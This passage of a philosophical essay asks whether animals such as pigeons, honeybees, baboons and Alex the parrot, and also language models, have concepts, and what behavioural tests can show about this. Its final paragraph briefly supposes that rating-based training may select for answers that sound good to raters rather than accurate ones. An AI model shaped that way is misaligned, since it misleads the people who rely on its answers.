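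How well an animal can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio, not the difference between them. Two items are easier to tell from four than seven are from nine, although both pairs differ by two. On a logarithmic scale, 2 and 4 are ln(4/2) = 0.69 apart, while 7 and 9 are only ln(9/7) = 0.25 apart. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual numerical cognition in pigeons*, trained pigeons to match displays by number and found that the birds represented small numbers more precisely than large ones, as expected.

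Suppose a pigeon can tell two quantities apart only if the larger is at least 1.2 times the smaller (an invented threshold), and that it has learned about groups of 38, 40, 47 and 50.

| Pair | Ratio | Can the pigeon tell which is smaller? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 50 | 1.25 | yes |
| 38 and 47 | 1.24 | yes |
| 38 and 50 | 1.32 | yes |
| 40 and 47 | 1.18 | no |
| 47 and 50 | 1.06 | no |
| 38 and 40 | 1.05 | no |

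The pigeon can represent 40 as fewer than 50 and 38 as fewer than 47. If these were thoughts built from separate concepts of each number and of "fewer than", Evans's constraint would require the pigeon to be able to think that 38 is fewer than 40 as well. Beck argues that it can't, and that this limit comes from the way it represents quantity rather than from random gaps in what it has learned.

One answer is that the pigeon never had a concept of 38. According to *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content*, animals like pigeons probably lack numerical concepts but could have "numerical-ish" ones, such as a concept of roughly 38. Such a concept might meet the constraint, because being unable to think "38-ish is fewer than 40-ish" is hardly a gap in the pigeon's thought when the two concepts cover nearly the same quantities.

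Another answer follows from *Epistemic Limitations and Precise Estimates in Analog Magnitude Representation*, which treats the imprecision as a limit on what the animal can know, not on what it represents. This matters because Evans's constraint is about entertaining thoughts. A person shown two jars with 380 and 400 beans can't see which has fewer, but can still wonder. Perhaps the pigeon can also represent 38 as fewer than 40 and just can't tell whether it is true. Its choices would look the same either way, so Beck's argument needs more than the finding that pigeons do badly when the ratio is close. It needs a reason to think that the pigeon's representation of "fewer" is just the process that compares the two magnitudes, which is a plausible claim about the mechanism in pigeons.

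### Rank and family among baboons

Social life gives an animal more to combine. Female chacma baboons in Botswana live in troops with a stable rank order. Daughters rank just below their mothers, so whole families outrank other families. In a playback experiment published in *Science* in 2003, Bergman, Beehner, Cheney and Seyfarth studied what the females know about each other. They combined recordings of one female's threatening grunts and another's screams, so that a listener would seem to hear a quarrel.

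Some of the quarrels reversed the order of rank, with the lower-ranking female threatening and the higher-ranking one screaming. Listeners responded more strongly when the two females came from different families than when they came from the same one. A reversal between families matters more because it could mean that one whole family was about to fall below another. The experimenters concluded that the listeners classify other females by rank and kinship at the same time.

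Baboons regularly hear *a* threaten *b*. When a recording has *b* threaten *a*, they seem to understand who is doing what to whom, although they have seldom or never heard it happen. This is close to the example philosophers most often use. A troop of 20 females has 20 × 19 = 380 such pairings, so memorising each one is not an attractive explanation. Surprise at an unusual sequence doesn't fully explain the response either, since reversals within a family are also unusual.

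Cheney and Seyfarth suggested that baboons have something like a language of thought, a system of mental symbols that combine as words do in sentences. Camp replied in *A Language of Baboon Thought?* (2009) that a diagram-like system would be enough to explain their abilities. A family tree with higher-ranking branches placed above lower ones represents both rank and kinship, and anyone who can read it can compare any two members. But it can't represent that one baboon is hungry, or that another has a sore foot. Baboons may well represent those things in some other way. The playbacks reveal a rich set of combinations within one subject, social relationships, and the listeners made them in response to calls they had just heard.

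### Do combined calls express combined thoughts?

Animals also combine calls. The clearest experiments are by Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues on the Japanese tit, a small songbird. It has an alert call, which makes other tits scan for danger, and a recruitment call, which makes them approach. When mobbing a predator, tits give the alert call followed by the recruitment call. In a 2016 study, tits that heard this combination both scanned and approached. When the experimenters played the calls in reverse order, the birds rarely did either.

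Japanese tits might have learned the usual combination of alert and recruitment calls as a single signal. So in 2017 experimenters replaced the recruitment call with that of the willow tit, a species that Japanese tits flock with. This tested recombination because the birds were used to the willow tit's call by itself but would not have heard it joined to their own alert call. They responded much as they did to the natural combination, and again responded less when the order was reversed.

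In both combinations, though, the meaning of the whole is little more than the sum of the parts, which linguists call trivial compositionality. A tall violinist, for example, is someone who is tall and plays the violin. In non-trivial compositionality, one word modifies the other, as in "bad violinist", which describes someone who plays the violin badly but need not be a bad person. In *Extensive Compositionality in Bonobos* (2025), Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend looked for both kinds in wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They analysed 700 recordings and noted more than 300 features of the context for each, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next.

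The researchers then adapted a method from linguistics that identifies a word's meaning from the words around it, using the circumstances of each call in place of neighbouring words. This put calls given in similar circumstances close together on a map of meanings. They checked whether each combination's place on the map depended on the places of its parts. Four kinds of combination met this test, and in three of them the meaning was not just the sum of the two calls, so one call seemed to modify the other. The researchers did not play combinations to listeners, as Suzuki had, and a correlation between calls and circumstances does not show what the caller intends or what the listener understands.

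An animal that combines calls may not be combining thoughts. A tit could be alarmed and also want company, and each state might produce its own call. The listener could likewise react to each call in turn, by scanning and then approaching. The effect of order is evidence against the simplest form of this explanation, but it doesn't rule out that listeners habitually treat an alert as the start of a signal. A non-trivial combination is harder to explain by two separate states, so the bonobo result would be important if playbacks confirmed it.

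The inference also fails in the other direction. A baboon's grunts and screams don't combine into anything like a sentence, yet a baboon that hears them seems to work out an entire social event. The honeybee dance gives only distance and direction, but bees use this information alongside what they know about the food. If animals think in combinations, their signals may show only a small part of that thinking.

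### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to neural networks

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used recombination to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. Their name for the phenomenon was systematicity. You do not find people who can understand "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", and the same seems to be true of the corresponding thoughts. Martínez-Manrique, in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, breaks the argument into steps:

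1. Much of thinking is systematic.
2. The only plausible explanation is that thoughts are compositional, which means that they are built from reusable parts whose meanings and arrangement fix the meaning of the whole.
3. Representations of this sort are what define a classical system, one that works by manipulating symbols according to rules.
4. So a neural network either lacks such representations and can't explain systematicity, or has them and is just a classical system built out of unusual materials.

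Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animal thought is systematic, as human thought is. Several philosophers, including Kim Sterelny and Daniel Dennett, denied that animals show systematicity in anything like the "John loves Mary" form. Others suggested that people have it because they have language. The baboon findings are some evidence against both views, though only for one kind of social relation.

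The argument that systematic thoughts must have parts also has a gap. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity as the ability to recognise every grammatical rearrangement of a sentence one recognises. Clapp and Duhau imagine a creature that would meet this definition automatically, because each of its mental sentences is learned whole, like an entry in a phrase book, and has no parts to rearrange. Inferring that thoughts have parts therefore requires a more demanding test than this definition.

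Fodor and his allies' challenge was to explain why systematicity had to follow from the way networks work. Passing such a test does not meet that challenge, since a trained network's systematicity might come from luck or from carefully chosen training examples.

### Artificial languages

For decades the evidence favoured the critics of neural networks. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn simple commands into sequences of actions. The networks learned to follow commands such as "walk twice" and "run and look", but their training included "jump" only on its own. They nearly always failed when given "jump twice", a command that a child who knows what "twice" means can follow without trouble.

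Artificial languages are useful here because the experimenter decides which combinations appear in training. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) review this work and distinguish two abilities. Lexical generalisation is the ability to handle a familiar word in a familiar kind of sentence, but in a position where the word has not appeared before. A network might be trained on sentences that use "otter" only as the subject, then have to interpret "the girl saw the otter". Structural generalisation is the ability to handle a new kind of sentence. A network trained on "the girl saw the otter on the rock" might have to interpret "the otter on the rock saw the girl", where "on the rock" describes the subject instead of the object.

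Standard transformers, the type of network behind current language models, were nearly perfect at lexical generalisation but failed almost completely at structural generalisation. This failure was partly due to the tests. Researchers later found that the notation networks had to answer in contained accidental patterns, such as a structure that always appeared in the same position, and that networks learned these instead. When the researchers changed the training data to remove the patterns, without changing any meanings, performance improved considerably.

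In 2023, Lake and Baroni tried a different training method. They gave a transformer a long series of small artificial languages, each with its own words and rules, so that it had to learn how to work out a new language from a few examples. In a made-up example, if "wug" means a blue dot and "tolo" means that the previous item appears three times, then "wug tolo" means three blue dots. The trained network did as well as people on new instructions and made some of the same mistakes. Critics replied that it failed on trivial variations. Millière and Buckner report, from 2025 work by Woydt and others, that it could not repeat an item more times than it had seen any item repeated in training.

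Whether that failure counts against the network depends on the standard used to judge it. Someone who understands "three times" should understand "nine times", so the failure suggests that the network had not learned the general rule. But people are not perfectly systematic either, and the network could be judged against them instead of against Fodor and Pylyshyn's ideal symbolic system.

### Unfamiliar combinations in language models

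Experimenters can choose items at random to avoid testing full-size language models on combinations from their training data. There are 10¹⁶ ways to pick four nouns in order from 10,000 common ones, and a training set of 20 trillion words (2 × 10¹³) has room for only a tiny fraction of them. If an experimenter draws four nouns at random and builds a small scene from them, such as an otter on a piano and a ladder behind a cathedral, that scene is almost certainly not in any model's training data. Current models easily answer questions about such scenes, including what would change if two of the objects swapped places.

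A sceptic could reply that the model has read about a great many things on top of other things, so it may interpolate between familiar cases without having learned anything like a rule. Millière and Buckner distinguish such interpolation from success on cases where training gives little support. They note that sceptics point to models whose performance collapses after a superficial change in how a task is worded or set up. Random nouns roughly test whether a model can interpolate, not whether it can succeed beyond that.

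Researchers can also examine how a model works internally. When a model reads that John is happy and Harry is bald, it has to keep track of which property goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that language models can do this by adding one numerical tag to the internal representations of "John" and "happy" and another to those of "Harry" and "bald". Such a system could mark any of Evans's four combinations just as easily, because the tag doesn't depend on what it is attached to.

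Yiwei Wu and others (2025) trained a transformer on short artificial programs and found that it developed circuits for storing the value of a variable and retrieving it later. Tang and others (2025) traced how a transformer generalised to new combinations on another artificial task, and found that some parts passed on information about position while others fetched the right item. In *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (2025), Redhardt, Akram and Schug found that ordinary networks learned to handle new combinations of familiar components when the networks and their training sets were large enough, provided the training examples covered the range of components well. In the networks that succeeded, the researchers could identify each component from the internal activity with a simple calculation.

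That last result bears on Aguilera Dreyse's objection about the bees, which was that a bee might use one mechanism for a yellow flower and another for a yellow hive, rather than a single ability for both. Nobody has been able to check this in a bee. In a network, researchers can test whether the same internal pattern represents "yellow" in both cases, and whether altering it changes both answers. In the small networks studied, both are often true. Researchers don't know how far this holds for the largest models, across everything they can discuss.

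Models have also failed to reverse a relation. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents, such as Tom Cruise and his mother. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but, given the parent's name, could identify the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. Models could make the reversal when the fact was in the prompt, so the failure was one of recall rather than an inability to think *bRa* as well as *aRb*. If Carruthers is right, a bee that uses "nectar is north of the hive" to fly south reverses a stored relation without such help.

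PotARCin, the coloured-grid test described earlier, is a harder test of the same general idea because a solver must use one newly inferred rule in several ways. The models' low scores on its new puzzles suggest that they recombine familiar concepts much more reliably than rules they have just worked out, though the scores do not show that models cannot recombine.

### Thinking only when prompted

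A language model does nothing until somebody gives it an input, which seems to make it purely reactive and to rule out stimulus-independence from the start.

The conclusion is premature, because Camp's requirement is about what determines the content of a thought. A passive reactor can think that John is bald only when a stimulus indicates that he is, whereas a prompt can trigger a thought without indicating that the thought is true. A model asked for an object that nobody has ever kept in a teapot may answer "a live otter" or "the deeds to a cathedral", neither of which appears in the question. A person who has such a thought because a friend asked the same question is not a passive reactor, and the apes in the frozen-juice experiment were also, in effect, asked a question.

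In Danón's scheme, a spontaneous thinker can also represent something when present stimuli suggest something else. Language models can sometimes do this. In the reverse-dictionary experiment described earlier, a model given a description paired with a wrong label learned to ignore the label and supply the right word. Models can also write at length about what would follow if a statement in the prompt were false.

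Language models still fall short of what interested Camp, which was a creature's ability to call up a representation when it has a use for it. A chimpanzee may pick up a stick because it has begun to think about termites, but a model has no thoughts to return to between prompts. A developer can run a model on an almost empty prompt, and it will produce text about something. But what it produces depends largely on chance, because the program picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. The model is then largely free from a stimulus, but that doesn't give it control over what it represents.

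Models come closer to this when developers run them as agents. A program gives the model a task, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results and runs the model again, sometimes for hours or days. After a while, the model is responding mostly to its own text and the effects of its earlier actions. An agent asked to fix a fault in a program may write a test first, although the request did not mention one and the test has no value in itself. Camp looked for the same structure in animals, a representation of something that is absent and wanted only as a means to a goal.

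The goal, however, usually came from the person who set the task. A timer can start an agent every morning, but it follows instructions that someone gave earlier. Camp's example of a lesser kind of freedom allows for this, since an animal reasoning about means may be pursuing an end set by hunger. So if stimulus-independence means being able to represent things that nothing present indicates, and doing so because it is useful, long-running agents show it in much of what they do. The evidence is thinner if it means starting to think about something unasked, and it would help to know what an agent does when its instructions run out.

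## Which tests a creature must pass

An animal can do well on one of the four tests and badly on another. Honeybees seem to use one belief about nectar for several purposes, but nobody has clearly shown that a bee notices when it has misclassified something. To say whether bees have concepts, we therefore have to decide which tests count. Several philosophers have combined parts of the tests into a single standard, while others deny that passing any of them is part of having a concept.

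### Newen and Bartels's four conditions

Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal Minds and the Possession of Concepts*, start with simple perceptual concepts. On their account, a creature has a concept of red if it meets four conditions:

1. It has a stable representation of red that it applies to a range of objects.
2. It can represent other properties of the same objects, such as their shapes.
3. It can pick out an object's redness even when nothing makes the redness stand out.
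4. It represents red as a colour, so that red has a place in a small network of related concepts.

A pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red may meet only the first condition. The second condition requires the animal to separate an object from its properties, so that it doesn't treat a red square as a single undivided pattern. The third requires that seeing a red square not be enough to determine the animal's response. An animal fails the fourth if it groups red with other signs of danger but not with blue and green.

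The main example is Alex, an African grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg studied for some thirty years. She taught him by having him watch one person answer another's questions and compete with the person answering for the questioner's attention. According to *Dominio conceptual en criaturas sin lenguaje* (Battaglino, 2013), Alex learned about 150 words, including the names of 50 objects, and could identify things by colour, shape, texture and number.

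In the most important test, Alex had to answer different questions about the same object. If the object was green and round, he had to answer "green" to "What color?" and "round" to "What shape?". *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how* points out that the object looked the same each time, so its appearance alone could not have determined his answers.

Battaglino gives Alex's accuracy as 80 per cent, while a reader's summary of Newen and Bartels's paper gives 85. If Alex had recognised every property but ignored the question and named one of the properties at random, he would have been right half the time with two possible questions and a third of the time with three. So the questions affected his answers. But an overall score does not show what kind of mistakes he made. Asked for the colour of a green object, he might have answered "blue", which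 is the wrong colour, or "round", which would suggest that he had not distinguished colour from shape.

Battaglino argues that Alex met all four conditions. He named the same property in different objects and different properties of the same object. He needed a question to know which property to name, so his answers were not fixed reactions to what he saw. He also distinguished questions about colour from questions about shape and material. Newen and Bartels contrast him with Rico, a dog who learned the names of up to 200 objects. Rico could identify particular objects, but this does not show he could group them into classes.

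One objection is that "What color?" may only have cued Alex to choose from one set of trained responses rather than another. An experimenter could have tested this by teaching him the word "purple" without asking him for a colour, and then asking "What color?" about something purple. If the question was linked only to the old answers, he should have given one of those. If he answered "purple", the question might still only have directed his attention to the object's hue, but that is much of what Newen and Bartels mean by representing the hue as a colour. The tests in which Alex named how two objects were alike would be better evidence if further research confirmed the results, because in those tests he supplied the word "color" himself.

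The fourth condition is much less demanding than Davidson's requirement of a whole background of beliefs. Hötte and Müller (2006), in *Towards an epistemic logic of concepts*, formally state a similar condition, that anyone who has a concept must also represent a "sibling" and a "cousin" of it. If we read these terms as in a family tree, green is a sibling of red because both are colours, and round is a cousin of red because it belongs to a neighbouring group, shapes. Round then needs a sibling too, such as square. The smallest set that satisfies the condition therefore has four concepts, such as red, green, round and square, each with a sibling and a cousin in the set.

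The philosopher Robert Brandom would not accept this as enough. *What Frege asked Alex the Parrot* reports that Brandom often compares parrots to thermostats, on the grounds that neither grasps the inferences that connect concepts. Someone who understands "red" knows that a red thing is coloured and is not green all over. Alex's answers show that he treated colours as a group, which no thermostat does, but not that he drew such inferences.

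Newen and Bartels's third condition is also weaker than Camp's requirement of stimulus-independence. Alex was answering a question about an object in front of him, so he could have met all four conditions without being able to represent anything absent. Danón's higher grades require that ability. Newen and Bartels have a separate category for representations that combine at least two concepts and depend much less on present stimuli. Their example is Kanzi, a bonobo who learned a system of symbols and used it to describe events and ask for what he wanted. They therefore allow a creature to have concepts before it can combine them freely, which is hard to reconcile with Evans's view that a concept is something a thinker can use in many thoughts.

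### Classifying something wrongly

Newen and Bartels accept Allen's condition that an animal should detect some of its own mistakes, but none of the four conditions concerns error. Error is central to Hans-Johann Glock's account of concepts. In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock (2000) holds that animals can have simple thoughts without language, and that their thoughts differ from ours in more than degree.

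As Monsó describes the account, an animal that classifies is trying to follow a rule, which it can break and need not be able to state. The ants that carry off live nestmates follow no such rule. Another animal might take a sleeping companion for dead, see it breathe and begin to treat it as alive. That animal seems to have a standard for what counts as dead and to have noticed that it misapplied the standard.

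Glock requires only that the animal could in principle realise its mistake, so an animal that had never discovered an error could still be classifying. Glock's condition is reasonable, since a careful animal might make few errors, but it is harder to test than Allen's. Researchers can instead look for flexibility by checking whether the animal sometimes withholds its usual response to a cue. But flexibility can have other causes. A pigeon that has eaten enough may stop pecking at pictures of trees without having changed its mind about which pictures show trees. A change in response is useful evidence when it depends on information about the category and the animal's motivation stays the same.

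Parellada reports that a vervet monkey mother keeps giving the same alarm calls even when she can see that her offspring has already spotted the predator. This suggests that she does not represent what her offspring believes. If Davidson is right that noticing a mistake requires the concept of belief, vervets probably cannot notice their own mistakes. On Glock's and Allen's accounts they still could, because an animal can find out that something was not an eagle without thinking about its own earlier belief.

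### A minimal concept of death

Monsó uses these accounts to work out what an animal must grasp to understand death. Psychologists who study children divide the scientific concept of death into seven parts: the dead no longer function, they cannot come back to life, all and only living things die, one will die oneself, death is inevitable, it results from a breakdown of the body, and its timing is unpredictable.

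An animal can have a concept of death without most of these parts. If we learned that some people would never die, "Smith died" would still mean what it means now, so an animal does not need to know that every living thing dies, or that it will die itself. It does not need to know what causes death, because having a concept of something does not require knowing its cause. It also does not need to think that the timing of death is unpredictable, because even we can sometimes predict it, as in an execution by guillotine.

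Monsó states the two remaining conditions, loss of function and irreversibility, loosely enough to include religious ideas of death. A Christian may think that the mind survives but still believes that the body stops working, and someone who believes in reincarnation expects the dead to return in a different body. The relevant functions are those that the animal itself takes to be typical of the living, so an animal with no idea of digestion does not need to know that corpses do not digest.

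On Monsó's proposal, an animal has a minimal concept of death if it classifies some dead individuals as dead with some reliability, where a dead individual is one that

- the animal would expect to have the functions typical of living things,
- lacks those functions, and
- cannot recover them.

The first clause distinguishes a corpse from a stone, and the third distinguishes death from sleep. The first clause also requires some grasp of life, which supplies the contrasting concept that Newen and Bartels demand. An animal can meet the definition even if it is sometimes wrong or recognises death only in its own species. Monsó also holds that understanding of death comes in degrees. Children take about ten years on average to master the full concept, but we credit them with some understanding long before then.

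Monsó lists nine kinds of behaviour that could be evidence of this concept or of an ability to acquire it. No single observation would be enough, but seeing many of these behaviours consistently in one species would be good evidence.

Some of the behaviours suggest that the animal expected the body to act as if it were alive. Chimpanzees hit and drag corpses and perform dominance displays in front of them, which would make a living chimpanzee react immediately. Other behaviours suggest that the animal has registered the loss of function. Monkey mothers sometimes carry a dead infant in one hand or in the mouth, or let its head go under water while they drink, which they would not do with a live infant. Dolphins and elephants have helped dying companions stay afloat or stand up. They do not usually help healthy companions this way, so they seem to have noticed which functions were failing.

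Monsó also treats unhygienic behaviour towards corpses as evidence that an animal has a concept of death. Ants and rats remove or bury corpses efficiently because they have evolved a fixed response to the smell. A chimpanzee that keeps handling a corpse risks disease, so that behaviour is unlikely to have evolved as a response to corpses. But it might come from another innate response, such as a mother's attachment to anything that looks like her infant.

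Irreversibility is the hardest part to test. Monsó suggests recording when mothers abandon a dead infant, and whether those that have already lost several do so sooner. Hormones do not always explain the timing, because some mothers abandon the body before their hormones change and others long after their menstrual cycles have resumed. However, the learning rule described earlier could also explain why mothers that have lost several infants abandon the body sooner. Each time the body fails to respond, the mother's expectation of a response weakens, and this change could carry over to the next corpse through stimulus generalisation.

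Researchers should also compare how animals treat dead and sleeping companions, as Monsó recommends, but a corpse is cold and soon smells different, and animals could be responding only to that. Watching what they do once the corpse is gone would be more informative. If a low-ranking male stopped avoiding a rival's favourite places after seeing the rival's corpse, but not after the rival had just been away for the same length of time, he would be using what he had learned about the rival for another purpose, without a corpse to prompt him.

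In most of the experiments Monsó reviews, researchers show animals a body or bones and record their reactions. African elephants, for example, were equally interested in the bones of relatives and of other elephants, and much less interested in the bones of other species. Monsó thinks such studies add little to ordinary observation. Monsó also doubts that Allen and Hauser's proposed drug experiment is promising, because no drug can reproduce the coldness, complete stillness and stiffness of a corpse, and an animal that always wakes up cannot show its companions that death is permanent.

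### Is passing a test evidence or part of the definition?

Monsó lists what the concept of death requires separately from the behaviour that would be evidence of it. Allen meant to make the same distinction when he compared his three conditions to blood on a suspect's socks, which is evidence of guilt but not a requirement for it.

Parellada thinks the comparison fails. We already know what murder is, so we can ask whether blood on a sock is a sign of it. We have no equally settled idea of what it is for an animal to have a concept, and Allen's conditions help to supply one. We can find out by observation whether a monkey meets each condition, such as detecting some of its errors. But observation cannot establish that a monkey meeting all three should count as having a concept, because that is a proposal about how to use the word "concept".

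Parellada takes the conditions to be sufficient for having a concept, though not necessary. Allen's wording gives Parellada some support. Allen argues that the ability to detect errors "can only be explained" by an internal representation that we can reasonably call a concept. This is a stronger claim than saying that the ability is a useful clue.

Parellada is right that Allen's argument depends on a view about concepts, but the three conditions need not include that view. Allen first infers an internal standard from error detection, and then says that such a standard deserves to be called a concept. Only the second step is about what a concept is. Later evidence could overturn the first step, as it could the inference from the socks. A detective might learn that the blood came from a nosebleed, and a psychologist might learn that an animal's apparent self-correction came from missing rewards.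 If the conditions were sufficient, no discovery about how the animal met them could show that it lacked the concept.

Observation can still change what people mean by "concept". Parellada quotes Kristin Andrews's example of someone who equates consciousness with the ability to feel pain and tests for it by looking for reactions to harmful stimuli. A meditating monk may ignore a pinprick, while a mimosa plant closes its leaves when touched. Since we have other reasons to think that the monk is conscious and the plant feels no pain, we revise the account and look again. Observations of ants led to a similar revision of the idea that having a concept is just being able to discriminate.

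### Concepts without abilities

If concepts are representations stored in the mind, a creature could perhaps have one without being able to pass any of the tests. *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition* (Quilty-Dunn 2020) defends this view, building on the work of Jerry Fodor. Fodor opposed what he called concept pragmatism, the view that having a concept consists in being able to do certain things, such as draw inferences. He thought that having the concept of a dog was just being able to think about dogs as dogs. Quilty-Dunn argues that even this requires too much, because a thinker may store a concept but be unable to retrieve it. He holds that having a concept is storing a symbol of the right kind in memory.

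Psychologists who believe in mental representations explain inference as a process that operates on those representations. Quilty-Dunn argues that this explanation would be circular if a representation counted as a concept only because the thinker could use it in inferences. But the circularity may be harmless. A chess piece is a bishop because of the rules for how it moves, and we can still explain why a player could not move it straight ahead by saying that it is a bishop.

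In the other argument, Quilty-Dunn imagines a thinker with very little working memory, the store that holds information while we use it. This thinker has the complex concept of a horse smaller than the largest Clydesdale on Earth, but their memory fails whenever they try to build a longer thought with it. Their memory, not the concept, prevents them from recombining it. If a chip gave them more working memory, they could immediately use the concept freely. Camp, who thinks of concepts as abilities, already accepts that an injury or a drug could block recombination without destroying a concept. Quilty-Dunn asks why a limit that members of a species are born with should be any different.

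An injured person used the concept before the injury, so we know what the injury blocks. But if no member of a species has ever used a state in an inference, we need some other reason to call it a concept of dogs and not just a dog detector. A defender of abilities could say that the state itself must be usable in inferences under the right circumstances. Quilty-Dunn accepts that even a follower of Fodor could agree, but points out that this requirement gives up the close link to tests that made abilities attractive.

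For Quilty-Dunn, a state counts as a concept because of its format. A sentence such as "this is a fish" has one part for the individual and another for the property, while in a picture of a fish the same lines represent both. Quilty-Dunn argues that the representations people use to track objects by sight are structured like the sentence. In one experiment, people watched frogs that could be seen either as one hopping over another or as the whole group shifting sideways. They saw a hop more often when the frogs faced forwards, but when triangles replaced the frogs, their direction made no such difference. The category of frog, not just the shape's direction, seems to have affected how people tracked the objects.

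Quilty-Dunn uses results on small numbers to argue that animals have similar representations. Guppies can tell a group of three from a group of four, but not six from eight. Both ratios are 3 to 4, so the two tasks should be equally hard for a system that compares approximate quantities. Jumping spiders notice the difference between one and two prey but not between three and six, although both ratios are 1 to 2. People have the same advantage with small sets, apparently because they can track three or four objects individually. The results are good evidence that guppies and spiders track individual objects, but much weaker evidence that a spider represents what it tracks *as* prey, which it would need to do to have a concept of prey.

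The view that concepts come in degrees is easier to explain if concepts are abilities than if they are symbols, because a child can gradually get better at reasoning about death but either stores a particular symbol or does not. Followers of Fodor can reply that the child's knowledge grows, not the concept, a distinction that Shea (2024) also draws in *Concepts at the Interface*. This reply removes only some of the disagreement. A young child who thinks that the dead will soon wake up does not yet meet Monsó's minimal conditions. On Fodor's view, the child could already have the concept of death and be badly wrong about it, provided that the symbol stands for death. Fodor's followers would still need to explain what makes the symbol stand for death and not for a kind of sleep, and the child's later inferences are an obvious candidate.

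The two sides can use the same successes as evidence, but they interpret failures differently. If an animal really cannot recombine its representations, Quilty-Dunn can attribute the failure to memory or another part of the animal's mind rather than to a lack of concepts.

### Ants, pigeons, honeybees and Alex

The table compares the four. Nobody has given them all the same tests, and Alex was a single bird with decades of training. Only Alex has a good claim to concepts by Newen and Bartels's standard. Honeybees have the best claim under the weak version of Evans's constraint, which Carruthers defends. None of the four clearly meets Allen's conditions, because there is so little evidence on error detection. The ants' removal of corpses meets none of these standards.

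| | Discrimination | Transfer | Error detection | Recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants removing corpses | Yes, by smell | Only to things with the same smell | No sign of it, even when the "corpse" is alive and moving | No evidence |
| Pigeons | Yes, including trees, water and one woman | Yes, to new pictures and new icons, though resemblance or variety may explain it | No clear evidence; they improve when food is missing, but this does not require detecting a misclassification | Little evidence |
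| Honeybees | Yes, including colours, smells and patterns | Yes, from colours to patterns and from smells to colours, though a repetition detector may explain it | No clear evidence | Good evidence in navigation, little elsewhere |
| Alex | Yes, by colour, shape and material | Yes, the same label for different objects | Not tested in the naming studies | Limited evidence, from naming several properties of one object |

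## What a pass shows when the candidate is a language model

A language model would get a "yes" or a "partly" in every column of that table. Models sort words into categories, apply relations to strings nobody has written before, correct some of their own answers and describe scenes that appear in no book. But psychologists designed these tests to rule out simple explanations of animal behavior, and a model's behavior has different simple explanations.

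The case of a horse called Clever Hans shows how much a test result depends on the right control. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof, and an official German study concluded in 1904 that the ability was genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been using slight changes of expression to tell when to stop tapping. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture. Hiding the questioner's face is a good control for a horse but would be useless for a language model, which sees no face and may instead have been trained on text containing the sum.

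Some arithmetic makes the point more exactly. The weight of a pass depends on how likely a creature with the concept is to pass, divided by how likely one without it is to pass anyway. A pass multiplies the odds that the creature has the concept by that ratio. Suppose we start with odds of 1 to 4, or 20 per cent, and that a crow with the concept would pass 80 per cent of the time and a crow without it 10 per cent. The ratio is 8, so a pass raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. Now suppose that a model without the concept would pass 60 per cent of the time, because its training text offers another route to the answers. The ratio is only 1.33, and the same pass raises 20 per cent to 25. (All these numbers are invented.)

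### What each test rules out

| Test | What a pass can exclude in an animal | What it leaves open in a model trained on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Guessing and, with good controls, reliance on a single cue such as a smell | The model may sort words by the other words people use near them |
| Transfer | Memory of particular items and, if the new items look different enough, resemblance to them | The items, close variants of them or the rule itself may have been in the training text |
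| Error detection | Correction by a missing reward, if the experimenter withholds feedback | The model may repeat the way people express doubt, or notice that a question looks hard |
| Recombination | A separate learned response to each combination | The model may fill in between the many similar combinations that people have described |

Experimenters can close some of the gaps in the right-hand column. Using random strings and randomly drawn nouns makes it very unlikely that the model has seen the test items before, and Ackerman's controls removed much of what makes a question look hard. Even with better items, a pass does not show whether the model represents trees or only the word "tree" and the words it tends to appear with.

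### Butlin's argument from function

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that a language model like GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, represents only words. The argument has four steps:

1. A state inside a system represents skin only if it has the function of carrying information about skin.
2. The parts of a system get their functions from what the whole system is for.
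3. GPT-3 is for continuing text in probable ways.
4. That job requires information about words and their order, but not about skin.

So GPT-3 may represent the word "skin", but it has no concept of skin.

One objection is that GPT-3 could answer trivia questions, and got 64.3 per cent right on one test without being shown any examples. Butlin replied that probable sentences tend to match the facts. GPT-3 might name Richard I as the king before John because it represents that John succeeded Richard, or because it represents that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. Butlin preferred the second explanation, partly because we would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions too.

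On Butlin's view, only a use that shaped how an artefact turned out can determine what its parts represent, so the other things people were already using GPT-3 for could not do this. Similarly, opening paint tins is not what a screwdriver is for, even though people use screwdrivers that way.

Butlin judged more favorably a chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care. Its job is to find out what is wrong with someone and recommend what to do, and it succeeds only if it represents the person's skin correctly. It would also benefit from representations with reusable parts, since swelling can affect an ankle or an abdomen, and these would help it meet Evans's constraint. The chatbot has never felt a headache, but Butlin did not think this ruled out its having the concept. A person can think about arthritis with a poor grasp of what it is, because the word's meaning depends partly on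 how the whole community uses it. A chatbot that uses the same words could share the community's concepts in the same way.

Butlin's third step is now out of date. Millière and Buckner warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model only predicts words because it was first trained to predict words. Developers then train models for other purposes, and this training shapes the resulting model, as Butlin required. Suppose they reward a model whenever a program it has written passes a set of checks. The model's success now depends on what the program does when it runs, so a state that tracks whether a list is empty is useful because it matches whether the list is actually empty. Butlin's first two steps then imply that the model represents the list.

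The case is stronger for agents because, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they adapt to the effects of their own actions. But the argument has to be made separately for each subject, because training a model to repair programs gives it functions that concern programs, not rashes or otters. A lot of training also rewards answers that people rate highly. If the raters prefer whichever answer about a rash sounds best, training selects for sounding good to them, and the resulting function may have nothing to do with skin.

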